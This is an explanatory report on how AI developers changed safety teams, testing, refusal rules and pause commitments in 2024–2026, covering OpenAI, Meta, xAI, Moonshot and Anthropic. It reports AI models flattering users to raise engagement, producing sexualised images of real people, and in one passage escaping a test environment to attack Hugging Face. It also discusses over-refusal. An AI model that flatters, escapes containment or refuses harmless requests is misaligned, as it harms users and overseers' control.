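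People told Fortune's Jeremy Kahn in 2024 that the team never received its 20% of computing power and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike made a similar complaint when he left, and Lawfare infers from it that OpenAI was no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. That goes further than the evidence, which shows that OpenAI gave other uses of the chips priority over this team. OpenAI could have settled whether the team received its 20% by publishing how much computing power it gave the team, but the pledge did not require it to.

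### Closed and reorganised safety teams

OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024 after its leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left. Three more changes followed:

- In October 2024 it closed AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AI that matches people at most work. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, had just resigned.
- In February 2026 it disbanded Mission Alignment, Superalignment's successor, after 16 months.
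- In July 2026 it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a research executive who became head of both research and safety. Heidecke left.

Many individual researchers also left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI over its approach to safety, estimated in Fortune (2024) that the company's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to 16.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI also disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies this. In The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said that research leaders for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, senior staff divide the work by subject, and the dispute is over whether they are still a team.

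OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that merging safety with research would give safety an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. This is plausible, since a separate team may discover a flaw only when it is hard to fix. Critics reply that a safety team is less able to delay a launch if it answers to the people building the model. The merger could therefore make ordinary problems easier to fix but releases harder to block.

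Chen also wrote in the memo that OpenAI was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn", as quoted in the newsletter AI Datum Point. This confirms from inside the company that safety staff had less time per model, but it does not show that OpenAI reorganised them to save money or speed up launches. The company was preparing to sell shares at the time, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a source who saw the wider departures as a way to remove underperforming leaders.

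The evidence of motive is stronger at Microsoft, which in March 2023 laid off the team that helped its product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording of a 2022 meeting about an earlier cut to this team. In the recording, an executive, John Montgomery, said Microsoft's top two leaders were applying very high pressure to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules, but lost many of the people who had helped product teams follow them.

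### Reviews that companies skipped or automated

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve major releases of their shared technology. In June 2024 Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. He believed it contained an early version of GPT-4. Microsoft at first denied using any OpenAI model in these tests, but later confirmed that it had run small trials with an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

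Microsoft had no exemption from full review for small trials like these, although such an exemption might be reasonable. The public learned of the trials only because a former employee of Microsoft's partner spoke up. Like "experimental" releases, the trials raise the question of how many people can use a model before a company's rules for releases apply. Microsoft's reason for bypassing the board is unknown, so commercial pressure is again only an inference.

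Meta began to automate its risk assessments for product changes. NPR reported in May 2025, from internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of them. Previously, human reviewers had to approve a change before it reached users. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said that it would automate only low-risk decisions, keep experts for new or complex issues and audit the automated decisions. However, the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

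Automation could improve such reviews if it frees experts from reviewing trivial changes. Its weak point is the questionnaire, because a product team that wants to launch describes its own risks, and the system can assess only the team's answers. A human reviewer can ask about something the team left out. The value of Meta's safeguard therefore depends mainly on how often people check the answers, and Meta has not published that figure.

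### Testing in late 2026

More recent system cards are far more detailed than those of 2024, but it is still hard to find out how long testing took. The safety overview of the Astra card lists seven main findings but not how long any of the tests took. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, wrote that the outside group Apollo Research had roughly three days to test the model. If this secondhand figure is correct, outside testers can still get very little time with a model that OpenAI itself considers a critical cybersecurity risk.

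OpenAI now records changes to the card. In the four weeks after publishing it on 3 September, the company listed six updates. One corrected health test results produced with the wrong settings, and another removed a chart that OpenAI thought might confuse readers. The corrections may be a sign of hurry, but a dated list is better than replacing the text silently because it lets readers see what OpenAI knew at launch.

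Testing that ends just before public release, including outside testing, is also no longer early enough, because developers' own staff use new models first, often with access to valuable code and computers. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers told OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before employees broadly adopt a model. By then OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software.

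OpenAI tightened its safeguards in response. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites both the attack and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability as reasons for stronger monitoring and containment during training. Astra had to pass tests of its behaviour before staff could use it, and OpenAI restricted access at first. OpenAI also paused internal work that did not comply with the new rules. These measures came after the July reorganisation, which counts against the fear that the merged safety staff could no longer slow anything down. But they also came after a serious public failure, so they give little indication of what OpenAI would have done without one.

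David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years and explained his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed the company's culture more than a missing rule. Robinson wrote that his colleagues tried to make good choices, but that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where slow planning and layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

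OpenAI answered that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). In November it arranged for outside assessors to work inside the company.

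OpenAI could also point out that it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the week of Robinson's essay, after the model failed its safety tests. This is good evidence that a bad result can stop a release even when competition is fierce. But it does not answer Robinson's complaint about the care OpenAI takes between launches, including whether it leaves enough time to find bad results. Outsiders could begin to judge that if system cards gave the date of each test and the version tested.

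## Rules on what chatbots and image generators refuse

Many system card tests measure whether a model refuses the requests it should. Developers decide which requests those are, and they often change their minds. Since early 2025 they have loosened rules on politics, sexual content and pictures of famous people, and tightened rules on self-harm, children and hacking.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

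A refusal can come from a written policy that the company trains into the model, from the system prompt or from a classifier.

OpenAI has published its policy, the Model Spec, since May 2024. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the policy into hard rules, which no customer can override, and defaults, which apply until a user or developer asks for something else. A hard rule forbids help with making a bomb, but the instruction not to abuse people is only a default, so ChatGPT will usually mock users who ask it to.

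Developers train the model on example requests with good and bad answers. The model learns a tendency from these examples that it may apply badly to a request unlike any of them. The company also places a set of instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Classifiers can block an answer that the model would otherwise give.

A company can change a system prompt or a classifier within minutes, and users notice only that the answers are different. In May 2025 somebody at xAI changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI reversed the change and started publishing Grok's prompts, which lets outsiders compare versions.

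A published policy gives only limited warning of such changes. OpenAI's Model Spec usually describes how the company expects its models to behave up to three months ahead, and OpenAI acknowledges that they do not fully follow it. Training can also change a model's answers while the text stays the same. OpenAI still publishes new versions, but it said in February 2025 that it would no longer announce every update in a blog post.

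### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means rejecting a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. XSTest, a set of test questions from 2023, includes harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. XSTest found that Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions with its original system prompt and 14% without it, so a few lines of text caused most of the refusals.

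Harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, so filters have the same problem with false alarms as OpenAI's GPT-2 detector. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, it blocks more than ten harmless requests for every harmful one.

Companies treat over-refusal as a fault in its own right because it can keep information from people who have good reasons to ask. A nurse may need to know which drugs are dangerous together, and someone fleeing an abusive partner may need to know how stalkers track phones. OpenAI also argues that it should not judge morality for everyone who uses its models, and that hard rules should limit intellectual freedom only where necessary.

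Refusals also work poorly when an answer could be put to good or bad use. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite fireworks, who might be doing a school project or building explosives. A model that can only comply or refuse has to guess the person's intent. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 to judge its own answer and give as much help as it safely can. The company reported that this improved both safety and helpfulness.

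The case against over-refusal is sound, but companies hear about pointless refusals more readily than about harmful answers. Users who meet a pointless refusal complain at once or switch to a rival, while the harm from a bad answer may come weeks later, to somebody who has never used the product. A company that relies heavily on user feedback will therefore tend to loosen its rules.

### What OpenAI loosened in 2025

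In 2024 OpenAI told its models not to produce content unsuitable for a professional setting, such as erotica and extreme gore, but it was already exploring exceptions, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content*. On 12 February 2025 it reclassified erotica and gore as sensitive content, which models could produce in appropriate contexts. Dangerous information and sensitive personal data remained restricted, and only sexual content involving minors was banned outright, according to Kowatek's *ChatGPT can now write erotica as OpenAI eases up on AI paternalism*.

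OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) encouraged models to give thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions. heise online's *Model Specs* noted that, around the same time, OpenAI removed warnings that told users a topic was sensitive.

Customer demand is a plausible motive, since some users had already turned to uncensored models they could run on their own computers. Kowatek's *OpenAI pledges that its models won’t censor viewpoints* suggests political pressure as another motive. Allies of President Trump, who had taken office weeks earlier, were accusing AI companies of censoring conservatives. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it was not trying to please the administration and had long believed in giving users more control.

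OpenAI loosened its rules on images on 25 March 2025, when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT. Its previous generator, DALL·E 3, was supposed to refuse requests for public figures by name. The new one would depict adult public figures unless they had asked OpenAI to exclude them. OpenAI also allowed hateful symbols in educational or neutral contexts. Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, described this as a move from blanket refusals to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm.

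OpenAI kept stricter rules for pictures of children and began refusing requests to imitate living artists. But public figures have to opt out of being depicted, which is easy for a president's staff to arrange, but a town councillor may never hear of the option.

The GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 led ChatGPT to praise bad ideas, feed users' anger and encourage impulsive acts, although the Model Spec still told models not to flatter users. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had limited flattery.

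Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and it launched the update because users in a trial liked it. Two days after the launch, it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said the decision to launch was wrong and promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the measurements looked good.

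The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people in the trial had also been more likely to return to ChatGPT daily, and that this had outweighed the staff's doubts. It also described an October memo in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year and wrote that OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. In the Model Spec, OpenAI promises not to optimise answers for revenue or for time on the site that does not benefit users. A target for daily users does not break that promise, but it gives staff a reason to make choices that come close to breaking it.

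### The plan for erotica

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults starting that December. He said that OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT out of concern for users' mental health and could now safely relax most of the restrictions. OpenAI postponed the change to the first quarter of 2026 and then postponed it again. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quotes a spokesperson explaining that other work was "a higher priority for more users right now".

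OpenAI indefinitely shelved its plan for an "adult mode" in ChatGPT in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that staff, investors and advisors opposed the plan. The critics feared that users would form unhealthy attachments to the chatbot and that sexual content would reach minors, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

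Commercial pressure does not always loosen rules. Erotica would probably have attracted paying customers to OpenAI, but some investors considered it a bad risk. The company was also cutting other products at the time, including Sora, so the investors' objections may not have been decisive.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about self-harm. His parents sued OpenAI in August. They alleged that Altman had moved up GPT-4o's launch to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible" (complaint quoted in the Los Angeles Times, 2025).

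In October 2025 the family amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had twice weakened ChatGPT's instructions. According to the complaint, OpenAI told ChatGPT in 2022 to refuse to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024, days before launching GPT-4o, told the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when a user brought up mental health or suicide.

The second alleged change came in February 2025, two months before Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025), the complaint alleges that OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from a list in the Model Spec. Time explains that this was the list of disallowed content. OpenAI instead instructed the model to take care in risky situations. In both versions, OpenAI forbade the model to encourage or enable self-harm.

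*News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint from the plaintiffs' side, asserts that OpenAI made both changes to increase engagement. The family therefore now accuses the company of intentional misconduct, having previously alleged reckless indifference. OpenAI's published policies can confirm what the instructions said, but not why OpenAI changed them. Keeping a distressed person talking can also be justified, because an abrupt refusal could leave them alone at the worst moment. But that does not justify continuing for months without guiding the person toward help.

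A technical weakness may also have mattered more than the wording. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade.

OpenAI declined to discuss the specifics of the amended complaint with the press, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. In a court filing in November 2025, it denied causing Adam's death and blamed his misuse of ChatGPT. It said its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred everyone from bypassing its safeguards. It also said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if that is true, the family could still have a case, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend help and also continue a conversation in a harmful direction.

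These are the two sides' claims, not a court's findings. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that in an earlier case against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, a judge let most of a family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026. More suits against OpenAI have followed. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

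### What OpenAI tightened afterwards

| Date | New protection |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Parental controls, with alerts to parents when OpenAI detects signs of acute distress |
| October 2025 | Retraining on distress and self-harm, with advice from more than 170 clinicians |
| December 2025 | A section of the Model Spec for users under 18 |
| January 2026 | Worldwide rollout of a system that estimates users' ages |
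| October 2026 | Less practical information about weapons for users under 18 |

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million of its 800 million users each week. In a test of conversations about self-harm that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, the retrained model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77%. The 9% failure rate therefore doesn't apply to ordinary use, but even a much lower rate would affect many people.

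The Raines had asked the court for mandatory age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm. OpenAI introduced parental controls, but it estimates ages instead of requiring every user to prove theirs. Altman said in September 2025 that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with teenagers, even in fiction. For adults, OpenAI trained it to respond better to conversations about self-harm and direct users to help. OpenAI says the December rules also call for extra care with teenagers on subjects such as romantic roleplay, eating disorders and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

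*OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October 2026 limits on weapons information apply to teenagers even when a question "appears harmless". OpenAI thus accepts refusing more harmless questions from teenagers. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also tightened its rules on past mass attacks, and that some of the new limits apply to users of any age.

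OpenAI's general rules have changed less. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values that include minimising harm and staying faithful to what people intend. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous version and found the most basic prohibitions unchanged. But one hard rule, which required models to control and communicate the side effects of their actions, became a default that users can override. Under its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, OpenAI still aims to "maximize helpfulness and freedom, while ensuring safety".

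### Meta's internal guidelines

In August 2025 Reuters obtained an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set rules for the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved it. The rules permitted chatbots to engage children in romantic or sensual conversation, but barred them from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The rules also allowed chatbots to give false medical information and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

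Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said the passages on romantic talk with children were mistaken and contradicted its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked. Two weeks later it began training its chatbots not to talk to teenagers about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or potentially inappropriate romance. By then a US senator had opened an investigation and 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies about protecting children. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls.

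It is hard to believe the passages were simply mistakes, because several departments had approved them. People who had attended meetings with Mark Zuckerberg also told Reuters that he had scolded product managers for being too cautious and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Their accounts are evidence that Meta wanted more engaging chatbots, but they do not show that Zuckerberg knew of the rules on children. Meta's private rules were looser than parents could have expected, though it did not weaken a public commitment.

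### Grok's image tool

xAI used permissiveness as a selling point. In August 2025 it gave Grok an image and video generator with a "Spicy" mode for sexual content, although its own usage policy forbade pornographic depictions of real people. In late December, X, the social network that xAI owns, made it easy for users to have Grok alter photographs that other people had posted. Many used it to undress women, and some used it on pictures of children.

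The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 Grok images and estimated that the tool had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of users and made them easier to identify, but anyone willing to pay could still use the tool to abuse people. The British prime minister's office called the change insulting to victims.

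Pressure from governments then led X to restrict Grok further. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened another two days later. X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes, including for subscribers, and would stop users from generating such pictures where they were illegal. Indonesia and Malaysia later restored access after X promised more safeguards.

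The new limits worked poorly at first. Reuters reporters tested Grok soon afterwards with photographs of themselves and colleagues, and in many cases told it that the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. Regulators had obtained a public promise within days, but they could not tell from it whether the filter worked.

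The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI had relaxed its controls on sexual material to make Grok more popular, and that Elon Musk had pushed staff to increase the time people spent with it. The Post's sources were former employees and others who knew the company. The commercial motive is therefore better documented for Grok than for OpenAI's changes to its rules on sexual content.

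### Kimi K3.1 Pro's missing training data

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tightened a safeguard even though this made its product measurably worse. It removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. A refusal rule would have given little protection, because people who download a model can train the refusals out of it. British and American government testers found that the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, helped with offensive hacking tasks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

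Moonshot noticed that the model became better at hacking as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) attributes the ability to security material in the general data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks. It then had two versions of the model attack recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each flaw. The version trained with the security material and tasks solved 90.5% of the tests, and the released version, trained without them, solved 81%.

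*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks. The removal therefore prevented 9.5 points of what would have been a 57.2-point improvement over Kimi K3, or about a sixth. It doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker needs only one success. General programming ability evidently carries over to hacking, so a developer that wanted a much larger reduction would probably have to give up some of the skill that customers pay for. Moonshot gave up little of that skill, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

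Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It said its new Kimi model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This standard sets no fixed limit on what Moonshot may publish, because it rises whenever a rival releases a model that is better at hacking.

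Moonshot also had reasons to look responsible. China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools a week earlier, and the White House had accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia chips. The removal was still real, and Moonshot went further than most developers by publishing results with and without it.

### Why some limits tighten

The commercial pressure on a refusal rule depends largely on whether the people it affects are customers. A user annoyed that ChatGPT refused a political question can cancel their account, but a stranger harmed when Grok undresses them in a photograph may have no account to cancel. xAI hears from such people mainly through journalists, courts and regulators, so a limit that protects them can stay loose until one of those intervenes. Meta and xAI both tightened their rules within weeks of public exposure.

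Self-harm is different because the user is also the person at risk. A company that follows users' immediate reactions can harm them, because those reactions can be a poor guide to their interests, as the flattering version of GPT-4o showed. Lawsuits and worried parents discourage companies from doing this. Moonshot acted without a known victim, but it faced pressure from two governments and had found a reduction with little downside for the company.

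Companies increasingly avoid choosing between these pressures by setting different rules for adults and minors. In October 2025, Altman promised adults more freedom, citing new protections, and OpenAI has since added stricter rules for teenagers while keeping broad freedoms for adults. This safeguard depends on how well a company can tell minors from adults. If 50 million of ChatGPT's users were under 18 and OpenAI's system recognised 90% of them, five million would still get the adult rules. OpenAI could recognise more of them by treating every doubtful case as a minor, but it would then wrongly restrict more adults, who are the customers most likely to pay.

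## Promises to pause development or withhold a model

A pause commitment is a company's promise to stop training a model, or to keep it from customers, if the necessary safeguards are not ready. Few safeguards could hurt a company's business more, because its rivals could move ahead while it waited.

On paper the procedure has five steps:

1. The company tests a model for a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.
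2. It compares the results with a capability threshold that it set in advance.
3. If the model has crossed the threshold, the company looks up which safeguards its policy requires.
4. It checks that those safeguards are in place and work.
5. If they are not, it stops training or withholds the model until they are.

A company that promises to pause development or withhold a model runs the tests, sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards itself, so it can loosen the promise without changing the commitment to pause or withhold. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023. It later changed the tests, thresholds and safeguards, and in February 2026 it changed what it would do if safeguards were missing.

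### Anthropic's promise of 2023

Anthropic withheld a model before it had made any promise to do so. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that just before ChatGPT came out, the company delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. He said the delay had "real commercial consequences".

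In September 2023 Anthropic made this kind of choice a rule in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and the stricter ASL-3 covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the central promise was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

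The promise depended on Anthropic noticing a dangerous ability in time, so the company planned a safety margin. A model that passed the tests was supposed to stay below the threshold even after a sixfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in method. New tests were due after at most a fourfold increase, so in theory no model could cross a threshold between tests.

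In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed sixfold margin, saying that the science was too immature to predict it, and lengthened the maximum interval between tests from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had led staff to test often rather than well. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also listed ways it had broken its own rules in the first year. One round of tests was three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. These lapses were small, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them. But the general requirements that partly replaced the sixfold margin and the three-month deadline are harder for outsiders to check.

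### ASL-3 and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first had to apply the stricter level in May 2025, before releasing Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold, so it activated ASL-3 as a precaution. The new safeguards included classifiers that screen requests and answers for help with such weapons, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for outsiders who bypass the classifiers, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

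Anthropic says the policy made it develop these classifiers. The claim is self-reported but plausible, because the policy required the safeguards before launch. A pause commitment can therefore work even if no pause happens, because it gives staff who want to sell a model a reason to help finish its safeguards.

On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a well-resourced foreign intelligence service. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing the model.

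Anthropic argues in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considers a universal jailbreak more likely than theft to cause this, and says that few employees could steal the weights. But one thief can publish the weights for everyone, as somebody did with Meta's first LLaMA. Anthropic had also promised the White House in 2023 to protect unreleased weights against insiders.

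The timing matters more here than in most cases because Anthropic changed a standard it was about to need. This suggests that the company could not meet the old wording in time, or was not sure that it did. It is an inference that commercial pressure led Anthropic to change the standard rather than delay Opus 4.

### Version 3.0

When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2024, it described its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". On 24 February 2026, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Anthropic now recommends safeguards for every developer at each threshold, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

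| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training and deployment | Explain the gap in a public report, and delay only in certain competitive situations |
| What rivals do | Irrelevant to the main promise | Decides whether Anthropic has to delay |
| Safeguards for more dangerous models | Stricter levels that Anthropic had largely yet to define | Recommendations for the industry, and a separate list of Anthropic's own plans |
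| Reporting | Reports on a model's abilities and safeguards | Reports on overall risk every three to six months |

The difference is clearest for models that could help an expert team create a weapon worse than any past pandemic. Anthropic recommends that developers at this threshold make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get past the safeguards or misuse a stolen model. That would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and under the old policy such a gap was a reason to stop.

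Anthropic did not withdraw the protections it already had. It still promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 safeguards whatever its rivals do.

The new policy came out the same day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei a deadline over military use of Claude. The timing was probably a coincidence. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that the company had already set goals under the new policy by 19 February, and a policy of this size would take more than a day to rewrite.

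### When Anthropic still promises to delay

In an appendix, Anthropic lists three situations in which its duties depend on competitors. The first two concern a "highly capable" model, which version 3.0 defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into a single year.

- **Anthropic leads.** If it has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
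- **Every competitor is careful.** If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make this argument, Anthropic will delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- **One competitor improves.** If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

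These promises do not require Anthropic to delay in a close race if one competitor is careless. Suppose four competitors are about level with Anthropic and three of them are careful. Anthropic has no clear lead, and because the fourth company is careless, Anthropic has no duty to match the other three. If each competitor independently had an 80% chance of being careful, all four would be careful only 41% of the time. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about companies whose work it mostly cannot see, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information and have to use its judgement.

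The duty to delay while in the lead applies when a company has the least to lose by delaying, because it is far enough ahead to wait without losing its place. In Anthropic's favour, a leader's pause also does the most good, because nobody else is about to build the same dangerous model.

Anthropic added procedural rules that make it harder to quietly use the argument that others would create the danger anyway, though they still allow it. If the company relies on this argument while industry-wide risk is high, it must publish a report on what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, the benefits of going ahead, and what it has done to press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of the company's directors.

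### Anthropic's reasons and the objections to them

Anthropic named competition as a cause in the policy itself, which is the strongest grade of evidence of motive. It described a "collective action problem": if one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons in its announcement of version 3.0.

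Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous too, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study is complete.

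Ambiguous results are a real difficulty, but Anthropic already had a way to handle them. When it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it treated the threshold as crossed, as it did with Opus 4. Ambiguity is a reason to take precautions or write clearer thresholds, and Anthropic could do either without giving up its promise to pause. Anthropic also argues that ambiguous results will not persuade other companies and governments to act. That may be true, but its 2023 promise was about its own conduct.

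Ambiguity made the old policy harder to keep. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said this was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. A critic can fairly say that Anthropic rewrote the rule as its models approached the point where the rule would apply. Anthropic hardly disputes this, since it says it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

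Its second reason was that governments had been slow to act and had begun to prioritize competitiveness. Anthropic had hoped they would help coordinate the hardest safeguards, but it had not made the pause conditional on their help, so their failure does not by itself release the company from its promise. The reason has also weakened. Amodei now points to a White House accord on superintelligence that recommends outside evaluators inside AI companies, and to an incident hotline with China. Anyone who accepts that government inaction justified loosening the promise should see these steps as a reason to restore it.

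The third reason was that no single company can build some of the safeguards. Anthropic cited RAND's finding that the highest of RAND's security levels, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but decided that this would betray the purpose of the policy. That was more honest than keeping a rule that sounded strict but required little. Still, a pause commitment exists for the case in which the safeguards are impossible to build, and in 2023 Anthropic's policy was to stop in that case.

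Whether Anthropic was free to change the answer depends on what kind of promise it had made. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that the company could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. But he concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", like Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up before they sailed past the Sirens because he knew he would want to give in.

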